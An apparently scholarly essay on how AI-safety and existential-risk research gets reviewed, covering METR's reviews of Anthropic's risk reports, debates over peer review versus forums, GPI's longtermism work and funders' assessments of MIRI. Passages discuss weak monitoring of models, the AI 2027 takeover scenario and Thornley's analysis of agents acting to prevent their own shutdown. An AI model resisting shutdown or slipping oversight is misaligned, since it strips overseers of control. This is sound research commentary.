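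METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk had been low as of July 2026. But Jurkovic and colleagues thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. If they are right, this reason for thinking the risk is low will no longer hold as the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

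METR published its review in full, but readers could not see some of the evidence behind it. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these persuaded METR that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's warning corrects the overly favourable impression that the public report alone would have given, but outsiders cannot check whether METR interpreted the examples properly.

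Access has varied from one review to the next. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. For a later review, METR (2026) had a version containing five passages missing from the public text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The October review was based on less information than either of these.

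Reviewers with inside access can catch mistakes that a referee would almost certainly miss. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report that had used a staff survey as evidence that the company's models could not yet automate research. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests had shown that the model could not do such work. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, so the result was similar to a journal's request for revisions, but after publication.

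On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Two assessments followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose this removal, and it added a table describing what it could and could not discuss. Although the evaluators knew more than they had in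 October, readers could check less of the evidence behind their findings.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued against this sort of outcome about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can, since otherwise nobody can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra concedes that trade secrets make full openness impossible. In the November assessment, the company decided what was secret, and a well-intentioned evaluator fell far short of full openness.

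### Thorstad's objections

In June 2023 Thorstad, who had been one of Carlsmith's reviewers, argued on his blog that effective altruists had no adequate substitute for peer review. In his view, blogs and forums are not independent, because they belong to a movement and favour its views, and their commenters are seldom leading specialists. Reviewers have reason to be polite when the author knows their names, especially if the author's foundation is paying them. He also objected that reviewers could not block a report or demand changes. Most academics, he added, therefore see no reason to read such work.

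| Check | Who chooses the reviewers | Who knows their names | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal review | An editor | Usually only the editor | The editor |
| Comments and votes | Readers volunteer | Everyone, unless they use a pseudonym; votes are secret | Nobody, apart from moderators |
| LessWrong's yearly review | Readers volunteer | As above | Nobody; the post is already old |
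| Open Philanthropy's reviews of Carlsmith | The author's employer | Everyone, for most of them | Only the author or employer |
| METR's October 2026 review | The company and METR agree on it | Everyone | The company, which could also stop the review |

The last row shows a worse problem than any Thorstad described. The company under review could have vetoed METR's review, whereas a journal referee advises an editor, who can reject the paper. The company didn't use its veto, and METR's published criticism was severe, but readers can't know how often reviewers soften their criticism to avoid a veto.

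Concern about independence has also been most heated over METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR takes no money from those companies, but Gyges points out that free use of their models is worth a great deal. Gyges also argues that some of METR's other funding traces back to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, far fewer than the company it assesses, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

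Gyges writes polemically and admits to having no proof for part of the argument about funding. The social ties, which METR discloses, and the company's power to end the arrangement are real problems, but they don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. But in each of its 2026 reviews of the reports' sections on misalignment and automated research, METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low. Outsiders have few ways to tell whether an evaluator less closely tied to Anthropic would have agreed.

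Thorstad's criticism about expertise is well supported for forum comments, since Shah, who knows the forums well, made much the same complaint. It applies less to the other arrangements. Open Philanthropy's reviewers included academic philosophers, and METR's staff, who test advanced models for a living, may be better qualified on some questions than the reviewers a philosophy journal would normally use.

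The evidence on anonymity is mixed. Thorstad gave Carlsmith's argument one of the lowest estimates of any reviewer, in a signed review requested by the foundation that employed Carlsmith. This counts against Thorstad's claim that named reviewers have to flatter. But he had an academic job, and a young researcher hoping for a grant from the same foundation might have been more careful. The published record doesn't show who declined to review or left out their harshest criticism. Forum users can also write under a pseudonym, which protects them from retaliation, though a new account has no reputation and its votes count for little.

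These reviewers can't refuse publication, but it's unclear how much that matters, because an author whom one journal rejects can try another and has often posted a preprint already. A journal's more useful power is probably to make authors revise. In a survey that Thorstad cites, 89% of researchers said that peer review had improved their own last paper. They were judging their own work, but they had little reason to flatter the referees. A forum post is easy to edit, so Thorstad goes too far in saying that authors can't revise in response to comments that arrive after publication. But the post's author doesn't have to revise it, and if an argument in the comments is left unresolved, there is no editor to tell readers who was right.

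### Wei Dai's case for open discussion

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, argued in 2017 that online discussion was better than review before publication. He said that LessWrong researchers had not been overwhelmed by work from cranks and beginners, as defenders of journals had told him would happen without referees. He could quickly judge posts in his own specialty, and for other subjects he looked at the votes and at comments from informed people. He also argued that because every specialist could see all the new work in a field, only one of them needed to recognise a good idea and tell the rest. And because comments were public, people who made careless ones would harm their own reputations.

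Dai's argument works well for good papers that referees would wrongly reject, but less well for bad papers. NeurIPS committees often disagreed about which papers to accept, so it helps that any competent reader can draw attention to a good paper. But one enthusiastic reader can also bring a mistaken post to everyone's attention, and to correct it somebody has to find the mistake, write it up and persuade the people who have already read the post. Dai also relied on readers being able to tell which commenters are well informed, which regulars on a small site can do more easily than a civil servant who arrives from a search engine and can't tell them apart.

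Because everybody can see who criticised whom, Dai expects critics to be careful, while Thorstad expects them to be timid. Both effects are likely, and critics should become more timid as more money is at stake. In the discussion that followed Dai's argument, one participant suggested that a foundation could award grants on the basis of an online mailing list. Another answered that online discussion probably worked as well as it did because no money depended on it, and that tying grants to it would bring in politics.

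A researcher who commented on the EA Forum copy of Thorstad's essay gave a more recent defence of the forums. The researcher had published a paper both ways and thought that neither the referees' reports nor the LessWrong comments were better in every respect. But only people on LessWrong and Twitter had made the criticism that later turned out to be the strongest, which was that growth was faster than exponential, partly because of post-training (the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text). The researcher also reported 97 citations for the preprint and 7 for the peer-reviewed version.

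The comment does not name the paper, but the description fits METR's time-horizon study. METR estimated a steady doubling every seven months, which is exponential growth. If the doubling time is shrinking, a forecast that extends the original trend will predict each new ability too late. The objection matters because people used the paper to make such forecasts, and it would have been a strong point in a referee's report.

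NeurIPS publishes the reviews of papers it accepts, so other people can repeat the comparison. Even if they get the same result as the author, the comparison covers only one unusually famous paper, which drew far more comments on LessWrong than most posts get. The author also chose the best comment with hindsight. In March 2025, a reader would have had to find it among many others without knowing which would prove right. The referees had fewer chances than the commenters to make a lucky guess, but an editor made sure they read the paper.

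The citation count is even weaker evidence. The preprint came out more than eight months before the conference, so for most of 2025 there was no other version to cite. People often keep citing the version they read first, and machine-learning researchers routinely cite preprints of papers that have since passed review. Citation databases may also have treated the two versions as separate works because the title changed. Some of the 97 citations may have come from people who knew that NeurIPS had accepted the paper and trusted it for that reason. The count does show that many researchers, at least in AI, will cite a paper without waiting for referees, contrary to Thorstad's picture of academics who ignore such work. Finding out whether acceptance mattered to them would require asking them or looking only at citations made after both versions were available.

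### How often anyone verifies a result

Commenters and referees mostly read and argue, and few of them repeat an experiment. A small pilot study suggests that alignment papers seldom report a replication by anyone else either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on safety testing, two on the inner workings of neural networks and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though some such tests may have gone unreported. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations in some substance, so the authors were mostly willing to admit doubt.

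With only ten papers, the true share could be as high as 27.8% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common, which is fair if "common" means more than about a quarter of papers. But one person did all the coding, and the pilot didn't compare these papers with others in machine learning, where such checks may be just as rare.

The measure also gives a paper credit only for checks that it cites, which excludes most replications because they can happen only after the paper is out. METR's first preprint would probably have scored zero no matter how many statisticians later reanalysed its data. Navaie plans a full study of at least 30 papers with a second coder, but it will use the same measure. Measuring how much checking happens after publication would require following each paper for several years and looking for attempts to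 reproduce it.

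## Who gives extra credit to peer-reviewed work

Few people who use research on existential risk can check it themselves, so they rely on signs of quality, such as the name of a journal, university or author. Universities give peer review the most weight. Governments and at least one major funder have used unreviewed work, but they chose experts to assess it. Members of the public often don't know what peer review is.

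### Universities

A committee filling an academic job may receive hundreds of applications. Its members can't read everything the applicants have written, so they usually use publication lists to decide who gets a closer look. Rice and colleagues (2020, *BMJ*) examined the promotion rules of biomedical faculties at 92 universities around the world and found that 95% mentioned peer-reviewed publications.

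Committees often consider where work was published as well as whether it passed review. Heckman and Moktan (2020) found that, at leading American economics departments, economists with three articles in the field's top five journals received tenure (a permanent post) at a rate 370% higher than those with similar records in other journals. A researcher who spends two years on a report for a ministry may have nothing that such a committee counts, however good the report is.

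The formal rules of Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of university research, are more generous to reports. Public funding bodies use the results to share out about £2 billion a year. In the next round, REF 2029, the research itself makes up 55% of the score, its effects outside academia 25%, and the department's strategy, people and working environment 20%. Panels of academics grade each piece of work for originality, significance and rigour. Reports and working papers are eligible, and the panels may not judge work by its journal's prestige instead of reading it. A report that changed government policy can also earn credit for its effects.

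Each university still has to choose what to submit by predicting how a panel will grade it. Acceptance by a good journal is an easy sign to use, so a cautious department may pass over a report that the panel would have graded highly. Most submissions to the 2021 round were journal articles, but that doesn't prove prejudice against reports, because academics mostly write articles.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI

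In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, which had published little in academic venues and worked on problems that few academics studied. The foundation asked MIRI for five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy and organised its own review of them, rather than deciding from the publication list alone.

Only one of the five had appeared in conference proceedings. Two were preprints, one was an unfinished draft, and MIRI had not written up the last, so it presented that one in person. Two of the foundation's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The foundation also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI program, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

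The reviewers mostly thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the conference paper, about a computer program that can reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. This is weak evidence that conference review and the foundation's review favored the same work, because it rests on one paper and one outside reviewer. The foundation had trouble finding anyone else qualified.

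The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving MIRI's chosen problems would do much to make advanced AI safer, although the foundation called this judgement tentative. The foundation had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but settled on $500,000 for one year. Most of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early, it might attract more researchers to the subject, and the reviewers might be wrong about its work. Even so, MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

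MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed unless they talked at length with its staff. That may have been true, but poor research could be defended in the same way. MIRI's staff also said they had offered a paper written for academic readers, which the foundation left out because it didn't meet other criteria. The selection may therefore have made MIRI look weaker by academic standards than it was.

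Open Philanthropy changed its mind the next year and gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017*, 2017). The reviewer, a machine-learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field, had read MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. The foundation was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since by then it had made several others in the field. Its advisers were on balance still sceptical of MIRI's research.

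Neither reason concerned where MIRI published. Academic reputation still mattered a great deal, because the foundation trusted this reviewer partly because of the reviewer's reputation in mainstream machine learning. Smaller donors can't commission reviews from eight academics, so they have to rely on a larger funder's verdict or on the publication list. One critic on the EA Forum took both the verdict and the publication list as bad signs for MIRI, and bet $1,000 that the foundation's next review would be no more favourable. The critic lost, and the money went to MIRI.

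### What evidence reviews leave out

Researchers who survey a field also have to decide what counts as part of it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) analysed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found 2,666 candidates by searching two databases of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus. They added 117 more, including preprints that the databases had missed, by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then discarded the papers that didn't fit.

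That method left out most preprints, everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and any work that appeared after 1 November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh admit this, but it affects their main conclusion that research on AI safety covers a wide range of ordinary engineering problems and need not be about existential risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, such as resisting correction. People who worry about extinction have done much of their work on forums, so leaving the forums out is bound to make that worry look like a smaller part of the field. The review is good evidence that the other research exists, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the field that research makes up.

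*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a stricter rule and got very different results. It considered only main-track conference papers, using an AI model to classify 69,290 of them from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva criticises the field for concentrating on catastrophes and neglecting harms to Black people. The main-track rule excludes MIRI's workshop papers but allows METR's NeurIPS paper on time horizons.

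Both reviews relied mainly on peer-reviewed work, so their rules for choosing sources can't explain the whole difference. Their definitions of "safety" matter at least as much. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted papers on making ordinary models robust as safety research, while Silva put them in a separate class and reserved "safety" for highly capable systems and catastrophic risks.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, included preprints in their review of the harms of large general-purpose AI models. Preprints were common in their search results, and some were heavily cited. The team warned readers to treat the preprints' findings with caution and used them only to identify concerns people had raised. This is a sensible use of unreviewed work, because a preprint is evidence that someone has a concern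 even if its argument is wrong.

| Review | What it counted | What it mostly left out | Papers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Papers in two academic databases, plus some influential preprints | Most preprints; all forum posts | 383 |
| Silva | Main-track papers at ten conferences | Workshop papers, journals, preprints and reports | 69,290 |
| Domínguez Hernández and colleagues | Journal and conference papers, and preprints | Reports and commentaries | 167 |

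### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can't easily wait for journals when AI changes every few months. After a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the UK government and its partners commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular summary of the evidence on advanced AI. At an expert meeting the following year, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) and an Oxford institute discussed how such summaries should work. One difficulty was that requiring peer-reviewed research would make the summaries more rigorous but exclude the latest information, which AI companies hold.

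The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) allows sources that aren't peer-reviewed, because the field is moving so fast. Writers must cite "only high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limitations of the evidence. The report doesn't define high quality, so the writers have to judge it for themselves. The government wrote these rules for the first report and still had them on its *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page in July 2025, when the second was in preparation.

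The latest edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026 and has 1,451 references, according to a summary by the think tank BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Only ten of the first fifty references are to journals or conference proceedings. Most of the others are to preprints, companies' descriptions of their own models, or web pages. The opening pages list many AI products, so the share of journal and conference references is probably higher in the report as a whole. Some of the preprints have also passed peer review. For example, the report cites the 2014 paper that introduced "attention", a technique that modern language models depend on, as a preprint, although ICLR accepted it for its 2015 conference.

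*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts an asterisk next to a source if an AI company published it or employs more than half its authors, but has no mark for unreviewed sources. This makes sense because a company's report on its own product has an obvious conflict of interest, whether or not it was peer-reviewed. But an official who wants to know which claims have passed peer review would have to look up the references one by one.

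Bengio and colleagues distinguish sources more by the kind of evidence they offer than by where they were published. They consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for AI's role in cybersecurity. They warn that the evidence for dangers that depend on future abilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Peer review wouldn't remove that weakness, because referees can't observe future systems either.

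The report is itself a technical report, issued by a British government department as DSIT 2026/001. Subject specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior academics, to civil society groups, and to companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio, the chair, had final responsibility. This is far more review than a journal would arrange, although some reviewers worked for companies whose products the report assesses.

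### The effect of a famous name

Readers can mistake a university's name on a report for a sign of review. FHI's roadmap for emulating a human brain carried Oxford's name, but the institute published it in its own series rather than in a journal. Oxford's online archive lists Sandberg's final report with the University of Oxford as the institution, FHI as the publisher and "Reviewed (other)" as the review status. The label doesn't specify who reviewed the report or whether anyone could have blocked its publication. Oxford's name shows that the university employed the author, which is some evidence of ability but much weaker evidence that a particular calculation is right.

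An author's name can also affect peer review. Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, tested this with a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known younger researcher. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it for a journal and received over 500 reports. Some referees saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. In the main comparison, the referees had agreed to review before they learned who the author was.

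Of the referees who saw Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. The paper was the same each time, so Smith's name helped it and Inoua's hurt it. Referees could have judged the paper directly, although they may reasonably expect better work from a Nobel laureate like Smith. The experiment used a single paper and an extremely famous author, so the gap would probably be smaller between, for example, an Oxford philosopher and an independent researcher.

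Even a smaller gap would be a problem for independent organizations. Their researchers often have neither a famous name nor a university affiliation, so they need a journal's approval more. They may also find it harder to get that approval if the referees can see who they are. Anonymous review would help, but only if the researchers haven't already posted the paper online under their own names.

### What the public notices

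Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, asked whether non-scientists trust peer-reviewed articles more than preprints. In five studies in Germany and the United States, participants judged the credibility of research findings from one or the other. In the first two studies, participants found preprints just as credible as peer-reviewed articles. Once the researchers explained what a preprint was and how peer review worked, participants trusted preprints less, and a short version of the explanation was enough.

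The word "preprint" alone evidently meant little to participants. The explanation also implied that the difference should matter, so some may have been responding to that cue. People who have just read about peer review in a study are also more likely to think of it than people reading a newspaper. Heesen and Bright worried that abolishing review before publication would remove a guarantee that outsiders rely on. These studies suggest that many members of the public don't know about this guarantee, though journalists and officials may well know.

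Attention from the press and politicians often doesn't depend on peer review. In April 2025 a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. No journal had reviewed it, but *The New York Times* covered it the day it came out, and in May US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

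AI 2027 drew its credibility largely from its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. He had worked at OpenAI and had been ready to give up valuable equity in the company rather than promise not to criticise it. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years of AI, and several of its predictions came true. The team said more than 100 people had given feedback on drafts, but readers couldn't see what most of them had objected to.

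These were good reasons to read the scenario but weaker reasons to believe its dates, which depended on a mathematical model. In June a critic writing as "titotal" posted a long attack on that model on the forums, and the team accepted some of the points and revised it. Vance had read the original by then. A referee might have raised the same objections earlier, but a journal might have delayed the scenario by a year, which is a long time for a forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

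### The Singularity Institute debate

MIRI's supporters were arguing about the value of peer review years before Open Philanthropy assessed its work. In 2011 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had existed for more than a decade without publishing an article in an established peer-reviewed journal. Luke Muehlhauser, whom it had accepted as a visiting fellow, wrote a LessWrong post urging it to start.

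Muehlhauser thought that academics working on the ethics of machines were ten years behind Yudkowsky on the most important questions, partly because Yudkowsky hadn't written in a language they recognised. For example, Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what people would choose if they knew the relevant facts. Philosophers had already written a lot about this under names such as "informed desire", and a journal would expect an author to draw on that work. Muehlhauser also expected journal articles to reassure donors, make the institute look less like a cult and attract useful criticism.

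Yudkowsky suggested that a journal article would only let academics discuss an idea without losing face, and that the author would then have to write a second essay for anyone who wanted to understand the idea. Other commenters replied that good academic philosophy was readable, and one found it easier to follow than Yudkowsky's work.

Muehlhauser soon also set out the opposing case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (Muehlhauser, 2011). He noted that website articles seemed to have had more influence than the journal versions. He added that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, that journals were unreceptive to novelty, and that the institute could instead work with established academics. As an example of influence without journals, a commenter cited a recent philosophy dissertation from Rutgers, which had one of the top-ranked departments. The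 dissertation listed an unreviewed 2001 work by Yudkowsky as an inspiration alongside John Stuart Mill and John Rawls.

Another commenter defended peer review as a guide for researchers from neighbouring fields, who, unlike specialists, can't see for themselves whether an author has misrepresented earlier work. Referees help keep the author honest. This is probably the best argument for peer review in existential-risk research, where hardly any reader is a specialist in every part of a paper.

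In June 2012 Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute, defended papers against a critic who considered them a terrible way to discuss ideas. He agreed that nearly all the institute's research happened in conversations, emails and online posts, but said papers were for reaching people outside that circle. He argued that many able people are very busy and decide what to read partly by whether the author bothered to get it through peer review. Famous scientists receive many supposed breakthroughs from strangers and need a quick way to sort them.

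The critic suspected that people who dismissed the institute for lack of peer review would otherwise have found another reason to dismiss it, and asked who had become interested in existential risk through papers. Muehlhauser was still collecting examples and named only two people, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, both of whom became interested through Bostrom's article "Astronomical Waste". Both became influential. Beckstead led Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI, and Matheny later became president of the RAND Corporation, a large American policy research organization.

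Two such readers may matter more to a small field than thousands of ordinary ones. But we can't tell whether peer review attracted them, because Bostrom's article also had a clear argument and its author was a philosopher at a well-known university. Another commenter, whom Bostrom's papers had also drawn further into the subject, gave peer review some of the credit but gave more to the papers being clear, rigorous and self-contained. The critic pointed out that an author can achieve all of that without a journal. Muehlhauser answered that this took more effort than people thought, and that writing for a journal forced authors to make that effort. But if a journal required 30 hours of revisions that didn't improve a paper, he said, the institute would submit it elsewhere.

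## How ideas enter philosophy, economics and machine learning

Muehlhauser could name only two people whom a paper had drawn to existential risk. University centers hoped for a broader effect, in which researchers in established fields would use, criticise and extend ideas they had no part in creating. This disciplinary uptake usually begins when somebody restates a problem in terms that a field already uses. An economist who ignores talk of machines taking over may still recognise the problem of weighing faster growth against a higher risk of death. Specialists then have to come across the restated problem, and a few have to care enough to criticise it or build their own version. Finally, students meet the question in courses and write dissertations on it, and it no longer depends on the people who first raised it.

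The Global Priorities Institute spent seven years trying to get its ideas taken up in philosophy and economics. It had some success, but much of the response came from people it employed, hosted or invited. In machine learning, two of the best-known papers on AI safety spread as preprints.

### GPI's programme

In a guide for fellowship applicants, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) wrote that a paper could do good by reaching people who decide how to spend money or by leading other academics to work on an important question. It considered academic prestige critical for the second purpose but irrelevant to the first. GPI therefore aimed for leading journals, though it worried about drifting too far towards academic concerns. It gave low priority to papers that merely added to an existing literature, however excellent.

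It put at least as much effort into meeting people. The Global Priorities Institute's review of the academic year 2020–21, when it had about 15 full-time researchers, gives these figures:

| Activity in 2020–21 | Number |
|---|---|
| New working papers by GPI researchers | 7 |
| Papers newly submitted to top journals | 7 |
| Papers that journals accepted | 2 |
| Working papers by outside authors in GPI's series | 8 |
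| Outside participants at three online workshops | 118 philosophers and 61 economists |
| Outside participants who presented research there | 25 philosophers and 23 economists |
| Early-career researchers on a four-week programme | 26 |
| Senior academic visitors | 8 |

Several of the eight outside papers came fairly directly from contact with GPI, for example during a visit. GPI had no agreed way to measure whether this was working. It admitted making do with crude indicators, such as the number of papers published, and a project to find better ones stalled when its research manager resigned.

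The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) awarded one doctoral scholarship in each subject that year and ran an essay prize for master's students in philosophy. According to its farewell page, GPI had held 20 workshops by the time it closed, and 14 alumni of its predoctoral programme in economics had gone on to places such as MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics. The departments that took them evidently valued the training, but an economist who trained at GPI may still spend a career on other topics.

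GPI's staff also wrote for teachers and newcomers. Adam Bales and two outside co-authors surveyed the arguments for catastrophic AI risk in *Philosophy Compass*, a journal of introductory surveys, and three of his colleagues wrote an entry on moral uncertainty for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. These pieces add little new research, but lecturers can assign them to students.

The same page has GPI's final publication list. Its largest philosophy category, on future generations and existential risk, has 40 entries: 19 journal articles, seven book chapters, and 14 that were still working papers or technical reports. GPI staff wrote or co-wrote all but eight of the 40, and the list includes outsiders only if they had published in GPI's own series.

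### Strong longtermism and its critics

GPI's main theme from 2018 was longtermism, roughly the view that the most cost-effective way to do good is to influence the very far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended a strong form of it in a 2019 working paper. According to GPI's summary, they made one claim about which actions are best and another about what people ought to do. They argued that the first claim holds in a wide class of decisions and under many moral assumptions.

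Criticism of Greaves and MacAskill's paper began within the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which clearly didn't require its researchers to agree. GPI's report on 2018–19 summarises the paper alongside two other GPI papers, one on whether anybody can predict effects in the far future and one against inferring what people ought to do from what is best.

The best-known published objection is Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2023). Many longtermists believe the risk of extinction is high and reducing it is therefore enormously valuable. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. Suppose every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If people removed this century's risk entirely, the value would rise to v/r, a gain of exactly v.

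The gain doesn't depend on r. With a risk of 20% per century, the value of the future rises from four centuries' worth to five. With a risk of 0.2%, it rises from 499 to 500. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but less future to save, because the same danger returns in each later century, and the two effects cancel out. If later centuries are better than earlier ones, pessimism about risk reduces the gain. When the value of a century grows steadily (v, 2v, 3v and so on), the gain is v/r, which is five times the first century's value at the high risk and 500 times at the low one.

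Longtermists can avoid this objection if the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Thorstad thinks the arguments for expecting this are weak. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, a second paper, published in *Ethics* in 2024, argues that three common mistakes inflate the estimated value of reducing existential risk. One is ignoring the risks that remain after people have dealt with the one in question.

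Journals handle this sort of argument well because a referee can check every step. PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, counted 12 citations of the 2023 article by June 2025, a respectable number for a philosophy paper of that age. The article also drew at least one long reply on the EA Forum, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, which objects that the annual risk of extinction may be far below the 0.1% that economists have sometimes assumed. If so, much of the value is restored, at least when later centuries are better.

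Outsiders joined the debate, but usually after GPI had asked them to. The index PhilPapers has a short guide to the debate that allows a rough count of who took part. Besides the two works it treats as canonical, the guide names 11 others, and seven of these have an author from GPI's staff. Lara Buchak, Richard Pettigrew and Emma Curran wrote three of the remaining four, and all three had put papers in GPI's series. The fourth is by Michael Plant, who isn't on GPI's final list. GPI's staff also wrote four of the five works that the guide singles out as key objections. A single guide, written before 2025, will miss some critics. GPI also collected promises of 33 chapters for a volume on longtermism, 29 of them from outside authors, and Oxford University Press published the book in 2025.

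The two canonical works were Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which reached print only in that 2025 volume, and MacAskill's trade book *What We Owe the Future*. Neither had appeared in a journal, and the objections passed peer review before the central paper did.

### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares of MIRI and three co-authors posed the shutdown problem in 2015 as part of the wider problem of designing AI agents that would let their programmers alter them or turn them off, would not deceive the programmers, would repair broken safety measures and would stay this way as they developed. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, narrowed this to a problem a decision theorist could work on. The agent should shut down when somebody presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

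Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that expects its shutdown button might be pressed and can make this more or less likely without affecting anything else. Given some conditions on preferences that most decision theorists would find ordinary, the agent will act to make a press less likely if it prefers what it would do while running to being shut down. If it prefers shutdown, it will try to get the button pressed.

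An agent with no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed would be safe. The second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference, and the third that patient agents will accept a loss now to control the button later. To build a shutdownable agent, engineers must therefore make it violate at least one of Thornley's conditions. Thornley also argued that this problem belongs to decision theory, which should include a "constructive decision theory" of how artificial agents should choose, alongside the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose.

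Thornley posted the preprint on 7 March 2024, *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper on 8 April, and a version also appeared on the forums. Four responses from roughly the two years after journal publication suggest who was reading it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) is the clearest case of uptake. The three researchers, who work in Dublin, Lugano and Warsaw, derive Thornley's results from a different assumption, that a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of their preferences about the task. The two kinds of value then add up, so enough success at the task can make up for ignoring an order to stop. The researchers propose making the value of shutting down depend on what the person has asked for, and giving that request absolute priority over the task. This means abandoning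 the Archimedean property, a standard assumption that no outcome is infinitely more valuable than another.

Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers given a request. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked. Thornley's agents, he notes, act on general preferences. He also argues that the usual arguments do not show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe, the case that matters for existential risk, because a catastrophe would hinder many of the goals an agent might have. Finally, he argues that the proposed solutions make models perform considerably worse.

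The other two responses come from AI safety, where researchers had been discussing shutdown since 2015. Both address Thornley's later proposal, which GPI's list still gave as a working paper. Thornley proposes building agents that compare only futures of the same length and so have no reason to extend their own running time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this as a way to make agents shutdownable without making them uncertain about their objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the approach can reduce performance and that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed.

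All four responses circulated as preprints. Thorstad is a former colleague of Thornley's, so only Benavoli and colleagues are clearly outsiders who brought the tools of another field. But their response is substantial and includes its own proofs, and it isn't obvious that anyone at GPI would have thought to email them.

### A growth economist on existential risk

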